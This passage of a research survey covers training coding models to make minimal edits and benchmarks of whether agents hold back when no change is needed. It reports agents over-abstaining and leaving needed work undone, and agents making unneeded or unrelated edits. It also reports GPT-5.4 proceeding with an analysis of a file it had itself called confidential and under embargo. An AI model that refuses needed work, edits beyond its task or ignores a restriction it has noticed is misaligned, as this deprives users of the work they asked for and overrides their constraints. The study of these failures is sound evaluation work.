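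Suppose four attempts at a 20-line program all pass, and they change 1, 3, 3 and 9 lines. The mean edit cost is 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.15.

| Lines changed | D | z | P | R | R after standardising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | −1.00 | 0.269 | 0.987 | +1.02 |
| 3 | 0.15 | −0.33 | 0.417 | 0.979 | +0.32 |
| 3 | 0.15 | −0.33 | 0.417 | 0.979 | +0.32 |
| 9 | 0.45 | +1.67 | 0.841 | 0.958 | −1.66 |

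The rewards differ by less than 0.03, but the training algorithm standardises them again within the group to give the values in the last column. Training makes attempts with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely, so it makes the nine-line repair less likely even though that repair works. If the reward depended only on tests, all four attempts would score 1 and the model would learn nothing from the group.

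If the nine-line attempt had failed, only 75% of the group would have passed, which is below α. The other three attempts would each have received a reward of 1, so the one-line repair would have had no advantage over the three-line ones. Training used groups of eight, so the penalty could apply even if one attempt failed.

The condition on α made little difference. When the researchers applied the penalty to every passing attempt, 90.7% of Python repairs passed and 81.7% were minimal, almost the same as with α at 0.8. This makes sense because with β at 0.05, even the largest working repair scores more than 0.95, while a failed one scores zero. Raising β to 0.25 lowered the pass rate to 88.8% and the share of minimal repairs to 77.9%.

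With the best setting, 99% of the working Verilog repairs were minimal. That figure may be inflated, because the training and test programs came from the same collection and models had inserted the bugs in both. In the Python test, where people inserted the bugs, about 90% of the working repairs were minimal. A smaller model with 3 billion parameters improved much less on Verilog, from 34.1% to 37.4% minimal repairs, possibly because it rarely had enough successful attempts in a group for the penalty to apply.

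A model trained on Python with the penalty also made more minimal repairs in Verilog, and its pass rate there held steady. After Python training on tests alone, the Verilog pass rate fell from 57.1% to 48.8%, and the share of minimal repairs fell from 36.4% to 10.9%.

Smaller edits can also make an assistant faster. Some assistants use the original code as a draft of the answer and have the model check several of its tokens at once, which saves time wherever the code stays the same. With this technique, training with the penalty raised output speed by up to 15%, while training on tests alone lowered it by up to 35%.

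### Four ways to train on the same faults

Zhu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with three other ways of teaching Qwen3-4B-Instruct to make small edits. They used 4,141 programs, each with one to ten planted bugs.

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the known minimal repair.
- In rejection sampling, it made eight attempts and then trained on the three passing attempts closest to the known repair.
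- In preference optimisation, it learned to prefer the closest passing attempt to the most distant one.
- In reinforcement learning, it made 16 attempts, and each received a reward.

With e for the excess edit distance, the reward was

r = 0.1 − e for a repair that passes

r = −0.2 for a repair that fails

In the earlier example of a function that counts values above a limit, the minimal repair would score 0.1. The version with two extra checks had an excess of 0.358, so it would score −0.258, which is lower than a failed repair. The same is true of any working repair with an excess above 0.3. PRepair's reward, by contrast, always scores a working repair above a failed one.

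The researchers tested the models on the 14 fault types from training and on 20 new ones, such as swapping "any" with "all". They also measured general coding ability with LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems on which the model scored 32.6% before this training.

| Training method | Passed, familiar fault types | Passed, new fault types | Excess distance, new fault types | LiveCodeBench |
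|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Rejection sampling | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference optimisation | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning looked best when the model was tested on the kinds of faults it had seen in training, but most of its repairs failed on new kinds. The model had apparently learned to reverse the familiar faults rather than to find and fix bugs in general. It also lost almost half of its general coding ability. Its excess distance on new faults was tiny, but that figure covers only the repairs that passed.

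Reinforcement learning made the smallest edits of the three methods that coped with new faults, and it was the only one of the four methods that did not reduce general coding ability. Its larger number of attempts was not the reason, since with eight attempts per program it still passed 76.3% of the tasks with new faults, with an excess of 0.030.

The training did not make the model much better at repair. In a separate comparison with exactly one fault per program, the untrained model passed 74.5% and the trained one 75.3%, while excess distance fell from 0.089 to 0.024. The researchers think the model learned a preference for small edits, not a new skill. They got most of the effect by freezing the model and training a small set of added weights, which reached a pass rate of 79.7% and an excess distance of 0.051.

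They also varied the reward. Rewarding correctness alone gave a pass rate of 73.5% and an excess of 0.189. Rewarding small edits alone gave 77.5% and 0.070, which is surprisingly good for a reward that ignores the tests. But every program in this collection has a small known repair, so an edit of the right size is often correct. That reward might work badly on ordinary bugs, some of which need large changes.

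The training also led to smaller edits in Java, a language it did not cover. On Defects4J, a collection of bugs from real software projects, the 4-billion-parameter model's average edit shrank from 51.9 tokens to 35.3, while its pass rate stayed about the same, at 7.4% before training and 7.0% after. A 14-billion-parameter model also made smaller edits, and its pass rate went from 14.9% to 14.5%. The averages are rough because so few repairs succeeded.

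### Teaching a model what to copy

Supervised training can work better than it did for Zhu and colleagues. In *PAFT*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on 1,535 pairs of faulty and corrected programs, and used the pairs themselves to identify what to preserve.

Their program finds the longest stretch of tokens that the two versions share, then does the same with the code on either side of it, and so on. Tokens in the shared stretches are ones the model should copy, and the rest belong to the fix. Ordinary supervised training gives every token in the answer the same weight, but PAFT gives copied tokens twice the weight of the others:

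loss = sum of w × (−log p) / sum of w

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the correct token, and w is 2 for copied tokens and 1 for all others.

The effect of giving copied tokens twice the weight of new ones depends on the size of the fix. If 50 of the 100 tokens in an answer are copied, their share of the total weight rises from 50% to 67%. If 99 are copied, their share rises only from 99% to 99.5%, but the share of the one token that fixes the bug is nearly halved. Too much weight on copying could therefore stop the model from learning to fix bugs.

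In one real Java bug, a loop over a list of options used "break", which ended the loop at the first option that was switched off, instead of "continue", which would have skipped only that option. Without extra training, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B rewrote the condition and moved another statement, and its repair failed. After ordinary supervised training, the model fixed the bug but added a check for empty values. After PAFT, it changed only "break" to "continue".

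The table shows the same model's results on Defects4J. PAFT also presents small fixes before large ones and trains the model to predict the prompt as well as the answer, so the row with a weight of 1 differs from ordinary supervised training.

| Training | Bugs fixed in one attempt | Average edit distance in characters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 142.9 |
| None, but a prompt asking for minimal change | 8.3% | 148.6 |
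| Ordinary supervised training | 6.1% | 93.5 |
| PAFT, copied tokens weighted 1 | 8.3% | 111.2 |
| PAFT, copied tokens weighted 2 | 10.1% | 80.7 |
| PAFT, copied tokens weighted 4 | 8.2% | 106.9 |

A weight of 2 gave the most repairs and the smallest edits, and a weight of 4 was worse on both counts. The edit sizes are not strictly comparable, because each average covers only the bugs that the model fixed.

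Yang and colleagues' training improved the pass rate over ordinary supervised training for all three models they tested, on two Java collections. It also worked on new bugs, where Zhu and colleagues' supervised model failed. The data may partly explain the difference. Half of Yang and colleagues' training pairs differ by 11 lines or more, so the model could not succeed by learning to reverse a short list of mechanical faults.

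### When the reward makes a model too cautious

Penalties for large edits can also produce over-abstention. Zhong and colleagues, who had found that a strict prompt did little for Olmo3 7B, trained it with a reward that multiplies a test score by a similarity score:

reward = test score × 1 / (1 + 0.33s)

The test score gives 0.2 for code that compiles, up to 0.4 for passing tests that the function already passed, and up to 0.4 for passing tests that it used to fail. The number s is the size of the model's edit divided by the size of the developer's edit, where size is (characters changed + 1) × (lines changed + 1).

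A fully successful edit of the same size as the developer's earns 1/1.33, or 0.75. Returning the function unchanged earns about 0.6, as long as it still compiles and passes its old tests. A successful edit therefore earns less than no edit once s exceeds about 2, for example when the model changes about 42% more characters and 42% more lines than the developer did.

The training reduced over-editing. On a scale where 0 is the smallest edit among seven editors and 1 is the largest, Olmo3 7B's average fell from 0.54 to 0.20 on functions written by Qwen3.5, and by more than half on functions written by each of the other four models. The share of edits that passed all tests rose for code from four of the five models. But the model returned the function unchanged in 19.9% of cases, although every task required a change. It also tended to skip small but necessary edits, such as updating a name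 that had changed elsewhere in the program. The reward can explain only some of this behavior, because most of the unchanged functions did not compile with the rest of the requested change and would have received no reward.

### Programs with nothing to fix

None of these training sets includes a program that should stay as it is. Ke and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both discarded planted faults that the tests didn't detect, every pair in PAFT contains a changed line, and Zhong and colleagues' tasks all request an edit. The decision rule's p, the probability that an edit is needed, is therefore always 1 during training. The model can learn how much to change, but it isn't trained to decide whether to change anything.

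Zhan and colleagues asked such models to fix 1,512 programs that had no bugs, and compared several training rewards, including PRepair's. Their own reward, PreciseCoder, gives two thirds of the weight to passing the tests and one third to an F1 score, with precision and recall measured much as in the *Precise Debugging Benchmark*. They also trained a version for which they added 1,055 correct programs to the 5,274 faulty ones. Its reward for faulty programs depended only on the tests, while its reward for correct programs fell with each line the model changed.

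| Reward in training | 4B: faulty programs fixed | 4B: correct programs unchanged | 4B: correct programs broken | 9B: faulty programs fixed | 9B: correct programs unchanged | 9B: correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 36.5% | 30.6% | 19.3% | 41.2% | 36.6% | 18.7% |
| Passing tests only | 55.1% | 19.3% | 17.8% | 63.9% | 30.7% | 11.4% |
| PRepair | 53.3% | 43.3% | 18.8% | 59.3% | 47.0% | 13.5% |
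| PreciseCoder | 55.3% | 48.0% | 13.5% | 62.5% | 51.6% | 11.8% |
| Passing tests, with correct programs added | 50.6% | 73.7% | 7.9% | 61.3% | 71.8% | 7.9% |

Training that rewarded only passing tests made both models more likely to change correct programs. Adding rewards for small or precise edits made them less likely to, even though no training example required leaving a program unchanged. The models trained with PRepair or PreciseCoder still changed about half of the correct programs, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, changed 52.0%.

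The restraint learned through PreciseCoder also required a lot of computation. On 99% of the correct programs, the 9-billion-parameter model kept looking for bugs until it reached its limit of 16,384 reasoning tokens. When it stopped sooner, it had usually mistaken correct code for a bug, and it left only 14% of those programs unchanged.

Adding correct programs to the training data had the largest effect, much as adding correct sentences did in grammar correction. It also made repairs of faulty programs more precise than training on tests alone did. The smaller model's precision rose from 30.0% to 53.9%. However, adding correct programs lowered the smaller model's pass rate by 4.5 percentage points and the larger one's by 2.6.

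Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the code has a bug. If breaking a correct program does as much harm as leaving a faulty one unfixed, and the time spent reviewing edits is ignored, the smaller model trained with correct programs does better than its PreciseCoder counterpart when fewer than about 54% of the programs are faulty. For the larger model, the figure is about 76%. The two approaches could also work together, because the runs with correct programs did not penalize large edits to faulty ones.

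A prompt may achieve much of this without training. When the researchers told the untrained 9-billion-parameter model to check the code for a bug and return it unchanged if there was none, it left 71.0% of the correct programs alone, about as many as the model trained with correct programs did. They tried this prompt only on correct programs, so it is unclear how many real bugs it would cause the model to miss.

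## Bug reports that were already fixed: agents that cannot do nothing

By the time a coding agent receives a bug report, someone may already have fixed the bug. The agent should then leave the code alone and say that no fix is needed. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents do this, and whether a prompt that prevents unneeded edits also makes them miss real bugs.

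Maintainers see reports of already-fixed bugs often enough that *Automated Root-Cause Subclassification and No-Code Fix Generation for Invalid Bug Reports* (2026) lists "already fixed" as one of seven kinds of invalid report. Gloaguen and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which duplicates made up to 49% of bug reports, although a duplicate can also describe a bug that is still unfixed.

### An empty patch as the right answer

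The researchers, from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar, built a benchmark, FixedBench, from 200 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real issues from open-source Python projects with the developers' fixes and tests. Normally an agent receives the code as it was before the fix. FixedBench applies the developers' fix first and then gives the agent the issue as if it were still open.

The right answer is an empty patch, meaning no changes to the code. Agents may still add tests, comments or documentation, which a filter removes before scoring. Any other changed line counts as a failure, even if it does no harm. A model can't do well by remembering the developers' fix from its training data, because that fix is already in place.

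The main test made it easy to see that the bug was already fixed. The agent could run the project's tests, and the fix was in the most recent commit (saved change) in the project's history. Even so, five models made undesirable changes in 35 to 65% of cases when the prompt contained only the issue. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone in 65.0% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 60.5%, and no model did so in more than 67%.

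Clearer evidence that the bug was fixed helped a little. When the project already included the developers' test for the fixed bug, the two models left the code alone in 72.7% and 70.0% of cases. The rates fell to 50.0% and 52.5% when the agent had no history and had to install the required packages itself.

### Four prompts

The researchers then compared four prompts. They also ran them on the original, unfixed code to check that agents still repaired ordinary bugs.

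| Prompt | Sonnet 4.6: fixed code left alone | GPT-5.4 mini: fixed code left alone | Sonnet 4.6: ordinary bugs repaired | GPT-5.4 mini: ordinary bugs repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue only | 65.0% | 60.5% | 72.0% | 60.8% |
| Edit the code to address the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% | 70.0% | 69.0% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% | 71.5% | 67.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or make no changes | 80.5% | 88.5% | 72.5% | 65.5% |

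Reproducing a bug means triggering it, for example by running the code with the input from the report. The instruction to reproduce the bug made almost no difference to Sonnet 4.6 and made GPT-5.4 mini worse, even though a fixed bug can't be triggered and the failed attempt could have prevented an unneeded edit. The fourth prompt differs mainly in one added line, which tells the agent to "report that and don't make changes" if the issue is no longer present. With that line, the rates rose to 80.5% and 88.5%, and agents repaired about as many ordinary bugs as before. The prompt also worked without the project's history, with rates of 72.9% and 85.0%.

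Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that agents have an action bias, a tendency to act even when they should do nothing, and that they hold back only when the prompt presents inaction as a success. A simpler possible explanation is that the agents followed their instructions more literally than a human programmer would. The third prompt requires a fix whatever the agent finds, while the fourth rules one out if the bug is gone.

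### Agents that notice the fix and edit anyway

An earlier post by ETH SRI, the researchers' group at ETH Zurich, describes how GPT-5.4 mini handled an issue in Django, a web framework. The model edited the code that connects to a PostgreSQL database before running any tests or checking the history, and it submitted the unneeded change. When the prompt allowed it to make no changes, it first tried to reproduce the bug and then left the code unchanged.

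To see how common this behavior was, Gloaguen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label what Sonnet 4.6 did in each run. The table compares the 130 runs in which Sonnet left the code alone with the 70 in which it edited it. All of these runs used the issue-only prompt.

| Behavior | Code left alone | Unneeded edit |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the project's history | 63.8% | 31.4% |
| Reproduced the issue before editing | 49.2% | 30.0% |
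| Stated that the bug was already fixed | 90.8% | 25.7% |
| Added a test | 69.2% | 41.4% |

In 87.1% of the runs with unneeded edits, the agent fixed something other than the reported bug. In one trace from the earlier post, GLM-5 found that a previous commit had fixed the reported issue, then changed unrelated code to fix a bug that didn't exist.

Sonnet sometimes knew that the bug was gone and edited anyway. With the issue-only prompt, this happened in 18 of the 70 failed runs, so about three quarters of the failures came from not noticing the fix. When told to reproduce the bug, Sonnet noticed the fix in 79.5% of runs (159 of 200), up from 68.0%. But it left the code alone in only 131 runs, so it must have noticed the fix and edited anyway in at least 28. With the prompt that allowed Sonnet to change nothing, it noticed the fix only slightly more often, in 81.0% of runs, but the share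 of runs in which it left the code alone was almost as high.

These counts are approximate. In a comparison with 50 hand-labelled runs, about a fifth of GPT-5.4's labels were wrong, and it missed a quarter of the labels a person had assigned.

More reasoning had little effect. As GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort rose from low to extra high, the share of already-fixed code it left alone rose from 61.5% to 65.8%, which is well within the margin of error. The main test, also at extra high, gave 60.5%, so two measurements at the same setting differed by more than the low and extra-high settings did.

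### Bugs that are only partly fixed

An agent that learns to say "already fixed" may say it even when the fix is wrong. To test this, the researchers had a weak model, GPT-5 nano, attempt the issues and kept 150 patches that failed the developers' tests. They applied each faulty patch to the code and gave the agents the original issue. The code still needed a change, so leaving it alone counted as over-abstention.

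| | Sonnet 4.6, issue only | Sonnet 4.6, no changes allowed as an answer | GPT-5.4 mini, issue only | GPT-5.4 mini, no changes allowed as an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly left the code alone | 70.7% | 81.3% | 77.3% | 93.6% |
| Repaired the bug | 8.7% | 6.0% | 5.3% | 2.9% |

Even with the issue-only prompt, both agents usually left the broken code alone. The faulty patches seem to have misled them, because Sonnet repaired 27.3% of the same issues and GPT-5.4 mini repaired 24.4% when those patches were absent. The prompt that had worked best on fixed code made the agents leave broken code alone more often.

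Suppose a report says that a function crashes when it receives an empty list. A complete fix must also handle a missing list, but an earlier patch handles only the empty one. An agent that runs the example from the report would see no crash, conclude that the bug is fixed and change nothing, even though running that example can't show that the fix is complete.

The prompt may still be worth using. Per 100 fixed bugs, it prevented 15.5 unneeded edits by Sonnet and 28 by GPT-5.4 mini. Per 100 partly fixed bugs, Sonnet made 2.7 fewer successful repairs with the prompt and GPT-5.4 mini made 2.4 fewer, differences small enough to be chance. If an unneeded edit does as much harm as a successful repair does good, the prompt helps Sonnet unless there are almost six partly fixed bugs for every fully fixed one. This calculation leaves out the harm from false reports. The prompt instructs the agent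 to say that the issue is gone, so a maintainer may close a report about a bug that is still there.

### Willingness to act and judgment

A prompt can change how readily an agent edits, how well it tells broken code from working code, or both. Signal-detection theory measures these two effects separately, and *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models. Sensitivity is how well a model separates cases that call for action from cases that don't. The criterion is how much evidence the model requires before it acts, like a confidence threshold.

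Let H be the share of cases needing an edit in which the agent edits, and F the share of cases needing no edit in which it edits. With z for the inverse of the standard normal distribution function,

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

A sensitivity of zero means the agent edits equally often whether or not an edit is needed. A higher criterion means the agent is more reluctant to edit. We can calculate both from the FixedBench results by treating the partly fixed bugs as the cases that need an edit.

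| | Edits when needed (H) | Edits when not needed (F) | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, issue only | 29.3% | 35.0% | −0.16 | 0.46 |
| Sonnet 4.6, no changes allowed as an answer | 18.7% | 19.5% | −0.03 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, issue only | 22.7% | 39.5% | −0.48 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, no changes allowed as an answer | 6.4% | 11.5% | −0.32 | 1.36 |

The prompt made both agents edit much less often, whether the earlier fix was right or wrong, and their sensitivity changed by no more than chance could explain. The partly fixed set contains only issues that GPT-5 nano failed to solve, which are harder than average, so the negative sensitivities don't mean that the agents judge worse than chance. The comparison between prompts is still fair because both rows in each pair use the same tasks.

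The agents could tell an untouched bug from a fixed one, since they repaired as many ordinary bugs with the cautious prompt as without it. But they could not reliably judge whether a fix was good.

### Is training the cause?

Gloaguen and colleagues think the action bias probably comes from reinforcement learning on tasks that always require a change. ETH SRI's post makes the same argument, saying that models have seen millions of bug fixes and been rewarded for patches, but never for concluding that no patch was needed. *What Benchmarks Don't Measure* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues more broadly that training on human feedback, together with benchmarks that score only task completion, produces a "compliance bias", a tendency to proceed without the necessary information or authority.

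FixedBench can't confirm this explanation, because it tests finished models and doesn't vary their training. Some of its results fit, such as the runs in which Sonnet identified the bug as fixed and edited the code anyway. The results for partly fixed bugs fit less well. A model that had simply learned to produce patches should have edited most of that code, but with the issue-only prompt the two agents left it unchanged in 70.7% and 77.3% of cases.

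Experiments that vary the training give better evidence. In the PreciseCoder experiments, rewarding only passed tests made models more likely to change correct programs, and adding correct programs to the training data reversed this. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found something similar in mathematics. They trained four small open models on competition problems, rewarding each correct answer, then tested them on problems that had no answer, for example because a necessary number was missing.

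After training on solvable problems alone, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct responded "I don't know" to only 2% of the unanswerable problems. When the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those, it gave that response to 90%. Accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on school-level problems and from 57% to 50% on one set of competition problems, but didn't change on another standard set. Even with this training, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, still answered 99% of the unanswerable problems.

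Every training prompt had offered "I don't know" as an answer, so permission to abstain was not enough for these models. Permission was enough in many FixedBench runs, which suggests that commercial coding models can still abstain after their training. The best-supported version of the explanation is therefore that training only on tasks that require an answer or a change can suppress abstention. It is unknown how much this explains the behavior of Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 mini, because their training data are not public.

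*AbstentionBench*, a 2025 test of 20 language models on unanswerable questions, found a similar problem. Fine-tuning for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. A careful system prompt helped, but didn't fix the models' poor reasoning about uncertainty.

### Agents outside programming

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on tasks such as booking travel, handling documents and transferring money. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair the agent should act, and in the other a single change means it should refuse or ask a question. In the first task of one pair, for example, the agent has to prepare a briefing from the approved 2024 version of a policy document. In the second, the document's metadata lists the version as 2024, but the official registry lists it as 2025.

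An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, models passed 80.6% of the tasks that required action but only 59.1% of those that required restraint.

*AgentAbstain* fails an agent that stops without explaining why, whereas FixedBench accepts an empty patch with no explanation. If *AgentAbstain* counted silent stops as correct, its best score would be about 75%.

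Here too, agents can notice a problem and still fail to act on it. In the three categories where the problem emerges only during the task, 74% of the failures came after the problem had appeared in a tool's output. Liu and colleagues call this a failure of compliance rather than awareness, but the figure shows only that the information was available. In one task, two GPS records taken within 10 minutes placed a walker at points about 7 km apart. None of the tested models questioned the records, but they may not have noticed the problem. In another task, GPT-5.4 stated that a file was confidential and under embargo, then produced the analysis anyway, so it failed to act on a problem it had identified.

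Liu and colleagues also added instructions to the system prompt. The mild version allowed the agent to decline or ask a question if it couldn't complete the request correctly. The strong version listed what to check, including contradictions and missing tools, and forbade the agent to proceed if any check failed.

| Model | Instruction | Acted when it should | Abstained when it should | Both correct | Sensitivity |
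|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 91.7% | 44.0% | 40.1% | 1.49 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Mild | 86.8% | 65.5% | 55.6% | 1.72 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Strong | 84.7% | 75.1% | 62.9% | 1.90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | 86.9% | 43.0% | 36.9% | 1.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Mild | 80.5% | 58.4% | 47.8% | 1.35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Strong | 87.6% | 67.0% | 58.2% | 1.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 76.1% | 79.0% | 59.1% | 1.73 |
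| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mild | 65.9% | 87.7% | 55.5% | 1.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Strong | 56.4% | 92.9% | 51.2% | 1.77 |

The instructions helped the two models that had acted too readily. Opus 4.7 had been about as likely to act wrongly as to abstain wrongly, and the same instructions made it abstain too often. The strong version also raised the sensitivity of the first two models, so a prompt that specifies what to check can sometimes improve judgment. But the people who wrote that version knew what kinds of problem the benchmark contained, which a developer usually wouldn't.

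Some newer models are less restrained than their predecessors. GPT-5.5 had a higher sensitivity than GPT-5.4 (1.78 compared with 1.37), but it was also more inclined to act, so it passed more of the tasks that called for action and fewer of those that called for restraint (61.2%, compared with 68.0% for GPT-5.4). DeepSeek V4 Pro was more inclined to act than V3.2, with almost the same sensitivity. The software that runs the model also affects the results. Moving Opus 4.7 from Anthropic's agent software to OpenClaw raised its rate of correct abstention from 79.0% to 92.2% but lowered its rate of correct action from 76.1% to 69.5%.

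Results from Dong and colleagues in October 2026 suggest that action bias is not a general trait of language models. They asked 44 open models whether a tool would help in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room or in a dangerously wet one. Of the 21 models with the most reliable estimates, 18 were biased against acting, answering yes too rarely. In a few, this was mostly a bias toward the word "no". A model's bias against acting on these questions also didn't reliably predict its bias on other benchmarks. Developers therefore have to measure whether an agent edits too much or too little on a given task before trying to correct it.

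The researchers then changed the two properties separately. They shifted the internal activity of four models towards saying yes, then trained each original model to imitate its shifted copy. This made the models more willing to act without significantly changing their sensitivity. Accuracy on other benchmarks rose where a model had been too reluctant to act, and generally fell or stayed about the same where it had been too willing.

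Training on the correct answers instead did raise sensitivity, and it raised accuracy on new questions of the same kind by 17 to 24 points, but the improvement didn't carry over to other benchmarks. If the same holds for code, an agent would need examples of good and bad fixes to learn to judge earlier fixes, because general practice in deciding when to act would not be enough.

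## Comparing agents' patches with developers' patches

Coding agents usually submit larger patches than developers do for the same bug. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared successful patches from 28 systems with the developers' fixes in SWE-bench Verified. Every system changed more lines than the developers did, and the median system changed 2.2 times as many. This may mean that agents over-edit, as models often do when they repair single functions.

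However, SWE-bench stores each developer's patch "minus test-related code", while an agent's patch includes any tests the agent wrote. An agent that makes exactly the developer's fix and adds a 20-line test will therefore seem to have over-edited. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, the system with the largest patches changed about 150 times as many lines as the developers, and it added or edited tests or bug-reproduction scripts in 320 of its 341 successful patches.

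### Removing one block at a time

Removing an edit and seeing what breaks is one way to test whether the edit is needed. Three Microsoft researchers did this in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, published in November 2026. They studied 7,660 successful runs by 18 models in GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent: 6,728 on SWE-bench Verified and 932 on DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages.

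Their program splits a patch into blocks of neighboring changed lines. It removes one block, reruns the task's tests, puts the block back and moves on to the next. A block counts as needed if removing it makes a test fail.

The researchers illustrate this with a function, `parse_date`, that stops with an error when it receives an empty string. It should return None, Python's value for "nothing". An agent's patch has four blocks:

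| Block | Tests without this block | Needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Check the type of the input | Pass | No |
| Return None for an empty string | Fail | Yes |
| Rename a variable | Pass | No |
| Write a debugging message to the log | Pass | No |

The needed share of this patch is 1/4.

Removing blocks one at a time can misclassify them. If two blocks both handled the empty string, the tests would pass with either one removed, so both would count as unneeded even though the patch requires one of them. The opposite error occurs when an unnecessary check is next to a fix, because the whole block then counts as needed. A complete rewrite of a function can form a single block and get a perfect score. Half of the developers' patches had only one block of code, as did 62% of Claude Sonnet 5's. The method is therefore better at finding unneeded changes away from the fix than at finding an oversized fix.

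The researchers also had to treat tests separately. SWE-bench resets the test files before grading, so removing an agent's test can't change the result. Their main measure therefore excludes tests. It is the share of code blocks in each patch that are needed, averaged over patches.

### What the extra lines contain

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did, close to Luo and colleagues' figure. Without test files, the ratio fell to 1.09. For code alone it was 0.86, so the median model changed slightly less code than the developers did.

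The researchers counted every test edit as extra, along with any other block that wasn't needed. On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of the extra edits were to tests, 21% to code, 13% to documentation and 5% to comments or formatting.

Many of the agents' tests were useful. The researchers planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code from 271 tasks. The agents' tests caught 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's own tests. About one planted bug in 20 escaped the benchmark's tests but was caught by the agents'. A project that expects a test with every fix would not consider such tests unnecessary.

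On average, 88.7% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were needed, compared with 86.4% in a developer's. Eleven models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers, and four showed no clear difference. The three that left more were all versions of Google's Gemini Flash. The table shows some of the results.

| | SWE-bench Verified: tasks solved | SWE-bench Verified: needed share of code | DeepSWE: tasks solved | DeepSWE: needed share of code |
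|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 0.900 | 67.3% | 0.790 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 84.4% | 0.889 | 67.3% | 0.749 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.4% | 0.789 | 68.1% | 0.730 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.6% | 0.922 | 41.6% | 0.814 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77.4% | 0.928 | 37.2% | 0.840 |
| Developers | – | 0.864 | – | 0.785 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 solved almost the same share of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded code blocks per task, compared with 0.34 for Sonnet. Across all 18 models, the share of tasks a model solved had almost no correlation with the share of its code that was needed.

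The results were different on DeepSWE, where the tasks ask for new features and the patches have about six times as many blocks. Code made up 58% of the extra edits and tests only 26%. Models that solved more tasks also left more unneeded code, with a correlation of −0.59 between tasks solved and needed share. Little of this correlation comes from stronger models solving harder tasks, which require larger patches. It was still −0.52 when the researchers compared each model with the others on the same tasks.

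### Why the tests decide what counts as needed

In these results, "needed" means only "needed to pass the tests". SWE-bench takes its tests from pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers review before merging them into the code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that such tests were written to validate one specific change. A test may therefore require a detail that another good solution would lack, or fail to check behavior that the project wants. The type check in `parse_date`, for example, counts as unneeded only because no test calls the function with anything but text.

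The developers' patches show how much the tests leave out. By this measure, a third of the developers' code blocks on SWE-bench Verified were unneeded. The average needed share per patch is higher because a one-block patch counts as much as a large one. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, the developers' needed share was only about 0.49, and two OpenAI models scored at least 11 points higher. The most likely explanation is that the tests there check only about half of what the developers wrote.

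The researchers therefore added a stricter check for SWE-bench Verified. For each code block whose removal had made no test fail, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote short scripts that called the changed code with various inputs. They ran the scripts on the agent's patch, the same patch without the block, and the developer's patch.

| Effect of removing the block | Share of 3,559 blocks |
|---|---|
| Behavior changed, and the developer's patch behaved like the agent's full patch | 35.5% |
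| Behavior changed, and the developer's patch behaved like the version without the block | 44.6% |
| Behavior changed, with a mixed result or no match | 8.5% |
| No change found | 11.5% |

Of these blocks, 89% changed what the program did, for example by raising or hiding an error on similar inputs, so a reviewer can't safely skip them. But the 89% includes the blocks in the first row, where the developer's patch behaved the same way and the tests didn't cover that behavior. The second row is closer to over-editing, because the agent changed behavior that the developer had left alone.

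The stricter check counts the first row as needed, which reverses the comparison with developers. The researchers also tried a lenient version that accepts any change in behavior.

| A block is needed if removing it... | Agents | Developers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes a test fail | 0.887 | 0.864 | +2.3 |
| makes a test fail, or removes behavior that the developer's patch shares | 0.925 | 0.970 | −4.5 |
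| makes a test fail, or changes behavior in any way | 0.978 | 0.970 | +0.8 |

Under the stricter check, 12 models left significantly more unneeded code than developers, and none left less. Among patches with at least two code blocks, the agents did 11 points worse than the developers. So the finding that agents leave less unneeded code than developers depends on tests that leave much of the developers' work unchecked.

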